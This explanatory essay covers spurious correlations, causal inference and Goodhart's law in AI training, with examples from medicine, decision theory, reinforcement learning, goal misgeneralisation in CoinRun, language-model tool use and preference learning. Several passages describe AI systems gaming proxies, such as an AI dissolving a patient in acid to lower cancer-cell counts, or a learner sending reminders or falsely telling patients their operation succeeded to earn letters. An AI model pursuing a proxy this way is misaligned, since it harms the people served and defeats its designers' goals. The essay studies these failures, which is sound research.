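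One objection is that groupings by skating ability would only seem to matter in small samples, and would stop mattering once we knew the true probabilities. Cartwright replied that such misleading correlations can be stable over time, show up in one random sample after another, and pass any statistical test we set. Selection effects support her reply, because they can make two unrelated things correlate within a group however large the group is. So nobody can choose K from associations alone, and the difference between effective and ineffective strategies depends on causal laws.

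Thirty years later, Cartwright called this argument "badly flawed", although she still accepted its conclusion. Her formula gives the effect of S when all other causes stay the same. People who try to bring S about usually disturb some of those causes, so even a feature that does cause success may help less than they hoped. California, for example, cut school class sizes to raise reading scores. Smaller classes can help children to read, but the state introduced them everywhere quickly, and there were not enough qualified teachers or classrooms. Worse teaching and worse rooms offset the benefit, and scores did not rise as hoped.

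### Suppressing extra heartbeats

A clinical trial from the late 1980s shows how badly acting on a predictor can go. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats because one of the heart's main pumping chambers contracts too early. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, noted that these beats were a risk factor for cardiac death. Irregular rhythms of this kind also predicted death independently of how well the chamber was working, so a weakened heart, one obvious common cause, did not account for the whole correlation.

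Doctors also had a plausible mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* quotes the standard account that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. Drugs that prevented the extra beats therefore looked like a sensible way to prevent deaths, and doctors often prescribed them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial's patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. According to the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, the investigators first gave the drugs openly to find patients in whom at least one drug suppressed the irregular beats by 80 to 90%. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to either encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. Because the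 assignment was random, the two groups should have had similarly damaged hearts.

The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. After an average of ten months, as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported, 63 patients on the drugs had died and 26 on placebo, which is 8.3% against 3.5%. Most of the extra deaths were from the very thing the drugs were supposed to prevent:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
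|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs had not simply failed to work on the beats, since the investigators had chosen patients whose beats they suppressed. Nor can we explain the result by saying that extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart. If that were the whole story, suppressing them would have been useless, and about as many patients would have died in each group. The drugs must also have done some harm of their own, by a route that the investigators could not identify at the time:

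drug → fewer extra beats → effect on survival unknown

drug → some other change in the heart → death

So the trial doesn't show what the beats themselves do. Perhaps they are harmless, or perhaps suppressing them saved a few patients while the drugs killed more. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild arrhythmias after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality. This is well supported for encainide and flecainide, but results from two drugs can't establish it for every way of suppressing the beats. Doctors can't set the number of extra beats directly, so every trial of this kind tests a treatment and not the beats alone. Cartwright later made the same point about California's schools, where the outcome was reading scores.

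The distinction makes no difference to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe flecainide to such a patient, but it matters a great deal to a company designing a new drug. It also matters which patients the result covers. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for applying the result to people with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had not included.

### The smoking lesion

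Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a rational person should ever act on a spurious correlation. Cartwright credits Allan Gibbard and William Harper with pointing out that such correlations are no grounds for action. They were objecting to Richard Jeffrey's approach, now known as *evidential decision theory*, which values an action by how good the outcomes would be on average, given that one has done it. It therefore uses P(outcome | action). *Causal decision theory* uses the probability that the action would cause the outcome, which we can write as P(outcome | do(action)).

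The usual test case is an invented one. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, some people are born with a lesion that causes cancer and also makes them want to smoke:

smoking ← lesion → cancer

Anna is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth 10 to her, and cancer is worth −100. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, and nobody else does. The lesion is present in 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, so 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer.

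Under evidential decision theory, smoking is worth 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −30 and abstaining is worth −0.1 × 100 = −10, so Anna should abstain. Causal decision theory instead uses the probability p that she already has the lesion, which smoking cannot change. Smoking is then worth 10 − 50p and abstaining is worth −50p, so smoking is better by 10 whatever p is.

The causal answer seems right, because if Anna abstains, she gives up something she enjoys and gets no protection in return. The case therefore seems to refute evidential decision theory, just as the insurance letter seems to refute the rule that effective strategies are the ones with P(G | S) > P(G).

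Defenders of evidential decision theory have an answer, known as the *tickle defence*. If the lesion makes people smoke, it presumably does so by giving them a craving, the "tickle", which Anna can notice before she decides:

lesion → craving → smoking

Suppose she feels the craving, and 90% of people who feel it have the lesion. Her risk of cancer is now 45%. If the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, she learns nothing more about whether she has the lesion by lighting a cigarette, and the risk is 45% whether she smokes or not. Smoking is worth 10 − 45 = −35 and abstaining is worth −45, so smoking is now also the better choice under evidential decision theory.

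Critics reply that Anna might not feel any effect of the lesion, which could make her slightly more likely to reach for a cigarette without her noticing why. The defence can be widened to cover this, since a deliberate choice presumably depends on a person's beliefs and wants, which an ideally rational person would know, but real people often don't. If Anna cannot tell how strong her craving is, her smoking is still evidence that she has the lesion. Evidential decision theory may then imply that she should abstain, even though abstaining is still pointless.

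The tickle defence shows that the two theories disagree less often than the example suggests. But it works by adding information until the spurious part of the correlation disappears, much as Cartwright's formula does by holding other causes fixed. Without that information, the conditional probability is again a bad guide to action.

Records of other people's decisions usually leave out the reasons for them. In the pneumonia data, patients without a blood test died less often, perhaps because doctors did not test people who looked well. A doctor deciding whether to order the test already knows how the patient looks, so she learns nothing about the patient from her own decision. A learner that has only the table can see that she did not order the test but not why, like someone who knows that Anna smokes but knows nothing about her cravings.

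### Choosing high scores and producing them

The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later defined them more formally.

Garrabrant also gives a test to distinguish causal Goodhart from the other kinds. Causal Goodhart disappears if we select cases where the proxy is already high instead of raising it ourselves.

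Suppose the hospital goes through the letters it has received and picks out the roughly 8% with a warmth above 2. Their average warmth is 2.64, and the patients who wrote them did well, with an average G of 1.32. If the hospital instead picks patients at random and writes letters for them with a warmth of 2.64, those patients' average G is 0.

Selecting cases by a feature can still give worse results than the feature seems to predict. The patients who wrote the warmest letters did only half as well as we would expect if we took the letters at face value, because some of the warmth came from temperament. This is *regressional Goodhart*, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for whatever else raises it. Garrabrant considers it the mildest of the four types of Goodhart effect, because the case with the highest proxy value still has the best expected outcome.

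Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of *extremal Goodhart*, in which the proxy leaves its usual range. In the first, the learner has fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a gentle curve, and the error becomes large only far from the data. In the second, the rule was correct for the cases it came from, but different processes operate elsewhere. They give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speed once the wind exceeds what it was built for.

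*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with its own goals. If patients choose clinics by their thank-you letters, a bad clinic can forge some. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from cases where the person using the proxy creates the incentive, as in the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras.

| Kind | Example | Does selecting high cases avoid the problem? |
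|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Hiring the surgeon with last year's best results, which were partly luck | No |
| Extremal | Dissolving the patient in acid | No |
| Causal | Making every patient sign a thank-you card | Yes |
| Adversarial | Trusting letters that a clinic forged | No |

The acid example is an extremal failure, as Armstrong says, and not a causal one, even though his AI produces its high score by intervening. To apply the test, imagine that the AI does nothing to anyone and just searches a complete record of everything that has ever happened to cancer patients for the lowest count of cancer cells. If someone had once dissolved a patient in acid, the AI would find that dead patient near the top of its list, so selecting without intervening would not avoid the failure.

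Records of only ordinary operations would have helped, but that is because they would have contained no acid. A fair test has to compare cases where an extreme score was found with cases where the same score was produced. By that test, encouraging patients to file tax returns is causal Goodhart, because patients who already pay a lot of tax do tend to be the ones whose operations succeeded.

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, classifies these failures differently, arguing that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding causal relationships. The mistake may be about which things cause which, the form of the relationship, or how random influences behave. On this view, an AI that uses acid has a causal model that omits the link from acid to death. That is true, and an AI that knew every causal relationship and could work out the consequences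 would not make this mistake or the one about tax. But the scheme does not separate the failures that selection avoids from those it doesn't, and a hospital needs that distinction to decide how to use its letters.

Manheim and Garrabrant themselves use "causal" more broadly than Garrabrant's test suggests. They include any case in which the action changes the relationship between proxy and goal, even if the person acting understands it perfectly. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. They also distinguish interventions by the point in the causal diagram at which they occur, and the surgery example has room for each of these:

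- The hospital can set the proxy itself, by having patients sign cards. They call this *metric manipulation*.
- It can change something between the goal and the proxy. If cured patients write letters because they feel cheerful, a drug that cheers everyone up will bring in letters from patients who still have cancer.
- It can change a common cause. A fitness programme before surgery could make patients both more likely to survive and more able to work and pay tax.

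The fitness programme is a good idea, but it stops the hospital from using tax as a proxy to predict who will survive. Once all the patients are equally fit, differences in fitness can no longer make tax and survival correlate.

A proxy can stay useful for selecting between options as long as the selection doesn't change them. Garrabrant's example is choosing between algorithms by their performance on test cases, which doesn't affect the algorithms. A hospital could likewise use old thank-you letters to decide which surgeons to promote, and the letters would be some evidence of skill. Once the surgeons knew that letters counted towards promotion, some would start asking for them, and the next year's letters would be worse evidence.

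Garrabrant thought that causal Goodhart was not much of a danger for AI. He could not think of a good example, and he noted that people usually avoid the crude versions: few eat caviar to become rich. He also expected that systems in a position to make such errors would easily avoid them, but later experiments, including one in Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart’s Law and Reinforcement Learning*, are evidence against this.

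His co-author disagreed even before those experiments. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, argued that causal errors are harder to avoid than the regressional and extremal kinds. He thought test environments rarely reveal causal errors, because people design them with simple causal structures and fix the available actions in advance. He expected the errors to appear only once AI systems acted in the wider world. He also claimed that working out causal structure is computationally intractable in general, but when a commenter asked in what sense, he conceded that computational complexity was not his field.

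One way to guard against an AI's mistakes is to make it cautious by having it prefer actions with small side effects. But the AI has to predict those side effects with the same causal model it used to choose the action. If it wrongly predicts that killing crop-eating birds will only save crops, it will also predict few side effects, because its model leaves out the insects that the birds eat.

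## Does learning by trial and error protect against false links?

The learners described so far mostly learned from old records. Many AI systems instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries an action, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more. Such a learner seems to be running experiments, which are the standard way to expose a spurious correlation. If it gives thank-you cards to a random half of its patients, equally many will recover in both halves, so it will have no reason to keep giving them.

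Old records contain E[R | a], the average reward R in cases where somebody took action a. A learner that picks its own actions can observe E[R | do(a)], the average reward when the learner sets the action itself. This is a good reason to agree with Garrabrant that capable systems would easily avoid causal errors, but only if the learner chose the actions in its data, those actions can separate the feature from whatever accompanies it, and the reward measures the goal. The card example meets all three conditions.

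### Learning from other people's actions

A hospital cannot send pneumonia patients home at random to see which of them die. A learner in that position has to use logs, which record what somebody else did in each situation and what reward followed. The trouble with logs, as da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues explain in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), comes down to one factor in a sum:

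E[R | s, a] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s)

Here s is the part of the situation that the learner can see, u is a hidden cause of the reward, and the sum runs over the possible values of u. If the person who acted could see or guess u, their action carries information about it, and effects of u appear in the log as effects of the action. This is confounding by indication again, and a longer log doesn't remove it.

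Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, studied the problem in a casino. A *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, is the simplest kind of trial and error, in which a player chooses again and again between machines with unknown payouts. Their casino has found out what draws gamblers to one machine or another, and it uses this against them. The original has two hidden factors, but one is enough to show the idea. Suppose that half of the gamblers are drunk, that sober gamblers are drawn to machine A and drunk ones to machine B, and that the machines can detect who is drunk. They pay out this often:

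| | Sober gambler (drawn to A) | Drunk gambler (drawn to B) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 10% | 50% |
| Machine B | 50% | 10% |

In the casino's logs, both machines pay out 10% of the time, because each gambler plays the machine that is worse for them. When an inspector assigns gamblers to machines by coin toss, both pay out 30% of the time. A learner that tried both machines but ignored the gamblers' state would also find that each pays out 30% of the time, and would have no reason to prefer either.

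Yet a gambler who notices which machine attracts her, and then plays the other one, wins half the time. Like the craving in the tickle defence, her inclination gives her evidence about the hidden factor before she acts. Bareinboim and colleagues concluded that a rational player in such a casino needs both observational and experimental data. A player can find the 50% strategy by trial and error, but only if she notes her first inclination each time and treats it as part of the situation.

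*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a larger test on twelve Atari games. An expert program could see the whole screen, but the learners saw it with some areas masked. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the mask hid the opponent. The expert tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner and could not return it, so centre shots looked much better in the logs of its play than they were.

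Their remedy was to make the learner assume the worst about whatever the log leaves out. For a single decision, the rule is

value of a ≥ P(a | s) × (average logged reward for a) + P(not a | s) × (lowest possible reward)

Suppose winning a point is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. In positions that look the same to the learner, the expert plays to the centre 20% of the time and wins 90% of those points. It plays to a corner the other 80% of the time and wins 60%. An ordinary learner would prefer the centre. The cautious rule gives the centre only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, because nobody knows how a centre shot would have done in the other 80% of cases. It gives the corner 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For longer games, the rule also assumes the worst about the position that follows.

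Each learner trained for a million steps. The ordinary learners were versions of the deep Q-network, a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate how much reward will follow each action.

| | Expert | Ordinary learner, own play | Ordinary learner, expert's play | Cautious learner, expert's play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
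| Road Runner | 16,560.6 | 1,154.0 | 1,168.0 | 27,414.0 |
| Average of twelve games (expert = 1, random play = 0) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The learner that played for itself had the same masked screen but no misleading logs. It had achieved very little after a million steps. Li and colleagues noticed that it gradually learned to play properly with longer training, and its scores usually started to rise after about three million steps. This supports the objection, since trial and error did eventually work.

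The results are weaker evidence about how much damage the hidden causes did. A learner without misleading logs did about as badly as the one that had them, so the mask and the short training could account for most of the failure. The main comparison also lacks a learner trained on logs from an expert who saw only the masked screen, so we can't tell whether caution helped by correcting for hidden causes or by correcting the common fault of overrating actions that are rare in the logs.

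### Always a coin at the end

A learner that chooses its own actions does not always test which features cause the reward. Once it has settled into a habit, it mostly collects data about that habit, and da Costa Cunha and colleagues cite work in which such narrow exploration strengthened misleading correlations. Even a learner that explores widely sometimes has no action that would separate a feature from the reward.

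The standard example comes from CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dealt with the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

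Trial and error could not have corrected this during training. The agent could choose where to run, but it could not move the coin from the end of the level. A reward for touching coins and a reward for reaching the end would have been the same for every successful run, so the agent could not have learned from playing which one the designers had chosen. Armstrong's AI had the same problem because it had only ever seen red doors.

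Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment close to Armstrong's maze. They trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line lay in its way. The agent had learned to follow the colour, whereas Armstrong's AI would have visited both objects because it accounted for the ambiguity in its reward.

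In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way did not seek out the moved coin and carried on past it. It still picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%, so most of those coins were probably just on the way.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The habit was harder to break in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. The agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In all these cases the designers varied the reward's position, because the agent could not move it.

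### A label that triggers a search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, produced the same kind of error in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, and let it search the web or run Python code before answering. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching usually helps, and 500 mathematical ones, for which code usually helps. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

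In each training run, they added one cue to every factual question. It was either a label that looked like a web-index entry, a tag marked "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these had any bearing on whether a question needed a search. To test the model, they gave it mathematics questions with and without the cue and counted how often it searched:

| Cue used in training | Difficult maths, without → with cue | School maths, without → with cue |
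|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. When the model had trained on the same questions without cues, adding one in the test raised its searching by at most 1.8 points, so the cues alone did not have this effect.

The model answers each question eight times, and training then makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. Suppose it searches in four attempts and gets three right, but gets only one right in the four attempts where it doesn't search. The average reward is 0.5, so the searching attempts score 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1 above average in total, and the others score 1 below. Training therefore makes the model more likely to search when given this prompt. But the prompt contains both a factual question and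 the cue, which always appeared together, so the model can learn to search partly in response to the cue.

Yang and colleagues then tried the reverse. They put cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, on the mathematics questions, and checked whether the model would run needless code on factual ones. It did not, beyond what it did after training without cues. One possible reason was that the model had not learned the mathematics task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy in mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Another was that the programming cues were simply worse at suggesting a tool. To separate these explanations, they swapped the cues:

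| Questions that carried the cue in training | Cue suited the tool | Cue suggested the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (the model learned the task) | 7.7 to 39.2 points more searching | 0 to 3.5 points more searching |
| Mathematical (it made little progress) | No clear effect | No clear effect |

So the habit seems to need both a tool the model has learned to use and a cue that fits that tool. Yang and colleagues infer that a model may become more vulnerable to such cues as it gets better at using a tool. This is plausible, since a cue can share the credit for using a tool only if using it earns extra reward. But the experiment compared only one task the model had learned with one it hadn't, and the tasks differed in other ways too. Each result also comes from a single run of 30 training steps on one model.

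Someone who checked only the answers might have missed the habit. With the web-index label, the model searched on 40.1% of the school maths questions, yet its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. The answer-tag instruction reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The model searched on 9.5% of the questions with that instruction, which cannot explain all of the 11.8-point drop, so the instruction must have interfered in some other way as well.

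Making the cue less reliable also helped, but it took more counterexamples than in CoinRun. Yang and colleagues used the answer-tag instruction as the cue and varied the share of cued training questions that were factual. On difficult maths, the extra searching was 21.7 points when all the cued questions were factual, 12.1 when 90% were, and 11.7 when 80% were. It disappeared at 70%. One counterexample in five was therefore too few to remove the effect, whereas one level in fifty had greatly improved the CoinRun agent. This is probably because the agent loses 10 points of reward when it misses a coin, while the model loses none for a needless search if it still gets the answer right.

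To remedy this, they had a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary use. A correct answer after one needless search earned 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. After this training, the cues raised searching on mathematics questions by no more than 0.3 points, and accuracy did not fall. The published results for this reward cover only mathematics, where a search is hardly ever needed, so we don't know whether the model also searched less when it should have searched.

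### When irrelevant numbers cost marks

Similar training has also made a model less dependent on irrelevant features. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, again rewarding it for getting the answer right. They tested it on ordinary problems and on copies with irrelevant numbers added. One copy, for example, had the phrase "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a question that involved neither a nor b. They measured the share of its accuracy that the model lost:

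loss = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered copies) / accuracy on originals

After 2,000 training steps, the loss had fallen from 39% to about 17%.

This result is consistent with the one about tools. A model that uses an irrelevant number in its calculation will usually get the answer wrong and lose the reward, but it can run an irrelevant search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Trial and error weakens habits that reduce reward during training, so a correlation that never leads to a wrong answer can persist however long training continues.

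Even when reward favours the right behaviour, the improvement can be uneven. Fu and colleagues also inserted a false hint into each question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. On the kind of problem the model had practised, training reduced the hint's effect from 13.1% of the largest possible effect to zero. But on long addition, which the model had not practised, the effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

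Fu and colleagues argue more generally that the model relies less on irrelevant features as its answers come to depend on its written reasoning instead of on hints. They report a correlation of −0.68 between the two changes (p = 0.065). That p-value fits eight data points, but their two training runs provide eight only if we count the starting points, where both changes are zero by definition. The drop from 39% to 17% is much better evidence than this correlation.

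### Experiments on the wrong outcome

Now suppose that the learner chooses its own actions, varies them at random, and has as many patients as it likes. Its reward is the number of thank-you letters that the hospital receives. It tries three changes, each on a random half of the patients:

| Change | Extra letters per 100 patients | Extra cures per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Better surgical instruments | 3 | 5 |
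| A reminder to write | 30 | 0 |
| Telling every patient that the operation succeeded | 20 | −2 |

The learner receives only the column for letters. It correctly concludes that reminders cause letters, and more of them than better instruments do. It has estimated E[letters | do(a)], but its designers needed E[cures | do(a)]. Further experiments would make the estimates for letters more precise but would provide no information about cures.

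Experimenting can even make things worse. If no hospital had ever sent reminders, a learner with only old records would not know that they worked. A learner that experiments will find out that they do, and will also find out that the lie about the operation works if it can try that too.

The heart drugs encainide and flecainide would have passed an experiment of this kind if it had measured only whether they suppressed extra heartbeats. The investigators discovered the harm because they also counted deaths.

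An experiment can therefore expose a false link to an outcome only if somebody measures that outcome. If the hospital counted cures in the same experiment, it would see that the reminders did not help cure patients. In practice, designers often use a proxy because the goal is slow, expensive or impossible to measure, and then the learner cannot run the experiment that would expose the false link. A learned reward can contain the same mistake by giving credit for letters as if they were part of the goal.

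### Must a capable agent understand causes?

A sufficiently capable learner might overcome these difficulties by working out how the world works. A theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) seems to support this. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that any agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, however it was trained.

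To see why, suppose that a hospital must decide whether to book a rehabilitation place for each cancer patient. A booked place is worth 1 if the patient survives and −1 if not, and not booking is worth 0, so the hospital should book when the chance of survival is above 50%. Now imagine a new treatment that saves a random share q of patients, and leaves the others with their old chance of survival, p. The chance of survival becomes

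q + (1 − q)p

If p is 20%, an ideal agent starts booking when q passes 37.5%. Someone who watches only the bookings can work backwards from that point to p:

p = (0.5 − q) / (1 − q) = (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2

We can then repeat this with patients whom some intervention has made fitter. If the agent now starts booking when q reaches about 16.7%, p must be 40% for this group. The agent's bookings therefore show that fitness raises the chance of survival, and by how much. The proof likewise mixes different interventions, finds the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes, and reconstructs the causal model from them.

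The general result covers every variable that directly or indirectly causes the agent's *utility*, the quantity it maximises. Real agents are not ideal, so Richens and Everitt measure their *regret*, which is how much less utility they get on average than the best possible policy would. When regret is small, errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to it, and the model may lack the weakest causal links.

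The theorem rests on several strong assumptions:

- The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and under random mixtures of them. It can know which intervention has occurred.
- Its decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the utility. Booking a place does not change who survives, but operating does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, according to its title, does this.
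- At least some changes in the environment must change the best decision.
- The utility function is known and stays the same throughout.

A few finely tuned environments are also exceptions. For instance, a variable that changes only the spread of the utility, and not its average, never affects the best decision, so the agent's behaviour cannot reveal it.

The CoinRun agent isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because it failed when the coin moved and so was not robust in the required sense. The theorem describes agents that already cope with such changes, and it doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. Richens and Everitt point out that if two causal models fit the training data equally well, the agent cannot learn which is right, and so cannot be robust.

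Even an agent with a perfect causal model can pursue the wrong thing. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse of their result, that an agent with the right causal model can find the best policy for any utility that depends on the variables in it. They present this as a possible explanation of how general competence can come from narrow training. But an agent can use the same model to maximise either cures or letters. If it maximised letters, its model would still correctly show that cures lead to letters and not the reverse, but it would send the reminders because they produce more letters. Its regret would be zero, since regret compares its policy with the best way of getting letters.

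Such an agent may not need to understand the goal, because the theorem requires it to model only the causes of its utility. If the designers in Armstrong's example scored an agent by how many cancer cells an operation left behind, the patient's death afterwards would not affect the score. So even if the theorem extends to decisions about surgery, the agent could meet its requirement without having learned that acid kills people.

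## Why do rewards learned from human judgements include side features?

A reward model can give credit for thank-you letters even if none of the judges it learned from cared about letters.

### How comparisons become a reward

Suppose that doctors look at patients two at a time and say whose operation went better. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every outcome has a reward r, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

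P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 between the two rewards gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so we can learn from comparisons only how much better one outcome is than another.

For each recorded choice, training calculates a penalty:

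loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the reward model gave the winner an 88% chance, the penalty is 0.13. If it gave the winner only 12%, the penalty is 2.13. Training raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's, with a bigger correction when the model gave the winner a lower chance. After many comparisons, r gives high values to whatever tends to win.

A learner can then be trained to maximise r. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method for language models, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons directly. It starts from a copy of the policy before training, called the reference, and asks how much more likely the policy has become to give each answer. The logarithm of that ratio, times a constant β, takes the place of the reward:

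loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser))])

π(winner) is the probability that the policy gives the winning answer, and π_ref(winner) is the same probability under the reference. Suppose training has doubled the first answer's probability and halved the second's. With β = 1, the policy now implies that a judge would prefer the first answer 80% of the time. With β = 0.1, it implies only 53%, so the policy has to move much further from the reference to imply 80%.

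DPO can also give weight to side features. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) point out that when rewards are weighted sums of features, fitting a reward model is the same calculation as DPO with β = 1 and a reference model whose weights are all zero. So whatever gives a side feature weight in one method will also do so in the other.

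### A scan and a letter

The simplest reason for a side feature to gain weight is that the reward model cannot see the goal clearly. Suppose the doctors examine every patient in person and always choose the one who is really better off, so letters have no influence on them. The reward model sees only the patient's file, which contains a scan reading M and the warmth S of a thank-you letter:

M = G + noise in the scan

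S = G + the patient's temperament

Let G and the two kinds of noise be independent bell curves, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model then has three equally reliable clues to G, namely the scan, the letter and the fact that the average patient is at 0. The best estimate is their average:

E[G | M, S] = (0 + M + S) / 3 = (M + S) / 3

We can check this using the error, G − (M + S)/3. Its covariance with M is 1 − (2 + 1)/3 = 0, and by symmetry its covariance with S is also 0, so neither clue contains further information that could improve the estimate.

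If the hospital writes a patient's letter itself and makes it warmer by 3, the estimate rises by 1 and G does not change. More records would not correct this. The weight on the letter might be 0.31 or 0.36 in a small sample, and it would be almost exactly a third in a huge one.

Using the letter makes the estimate more accurate. Its average squared error is 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the best estimate from the scan alone. The letter also helps predict comparisons. If two patients have the same scan reading but one wrote a letter that was warmer by 2, the doctors will have chosen the one with the warmer letter about 79% of the time. A reward model that ignored letters would predict 50%, and would do worse on every test that used the hospital's own records.

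How much weight the letter gets depends on the quality of the scan. If the scan's noise has variance v, the best estimate is (M + vS) / (1 + 2v):

| Variance of the scan's noise | Weight on the scan | Weight on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The reward model gives the letter no weight when the scan is perfect, because the letter then adds no evidence. When the scan is poor, the reward depends mainly on the letter.

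### Two ways for a side feature to gain weight

Moya and colleagues prove a more general result about rewards that are weighted sums of features. They divide the features into those that determine how good an outcome is and those that don't, and they assume that changing only the second kind would not change anyone's choice. For each comparison, let c be the winner's value of a relevant feature minus the loser's, and let s be the same difference for a side feature. The side feature will generally receive some weight if either of these holds:

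- E[s] ≠ 0, which means that winners and losers differ in the side feature on average. If winners usually wrote warmer letters, E[s] is positive.
- E[c × s] ≠ 0, which means that differences in the side feature tend to go with differences in the relevant one, in the same direction or in opposite ones.

In data from language models, side features often correlate with the quality judges want or with the kind of question asked. Complete answers tend to be long, so judges who want completeness will mostly choose longer answers. Questions about work tend to get formal answers.

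To see where the conditions come from, consider what stops training. The weights settle when the remaining errors no longer go with either feature. If the differences in reward are small, we can replace the curve σ(z) with the straight line ½ + z/4, which is within 0.02 of it for z between −1 and 1. With one feature of each kind, the weights w_c and w_s then satisfy two equations:

w_c × E[c²] + w_s × E[cs] = (2/β) × E[c]

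w_c × E[cs] + w_s × E[s²] = (2/β) × E[s]

For DPO, these weights are changes from the reference. Solving for the side feature gives

w_s = (2/β) × (E[c²] × E[s] − E[cs] × E[c]) / (E[c²] × E[s²] − E[cs]²)

The table shows some solutions for β = 1, E[c] = 0.1 and E[c²] = E[s²] = 1:

| | E[s] | E[cs] | Weight on relevant feature | Weight on side feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition holds | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
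| Winners have more of S | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| S goes with the relevant feature | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.13 |
| Both, with equal average differences | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Both, with half the average difference in S | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 |

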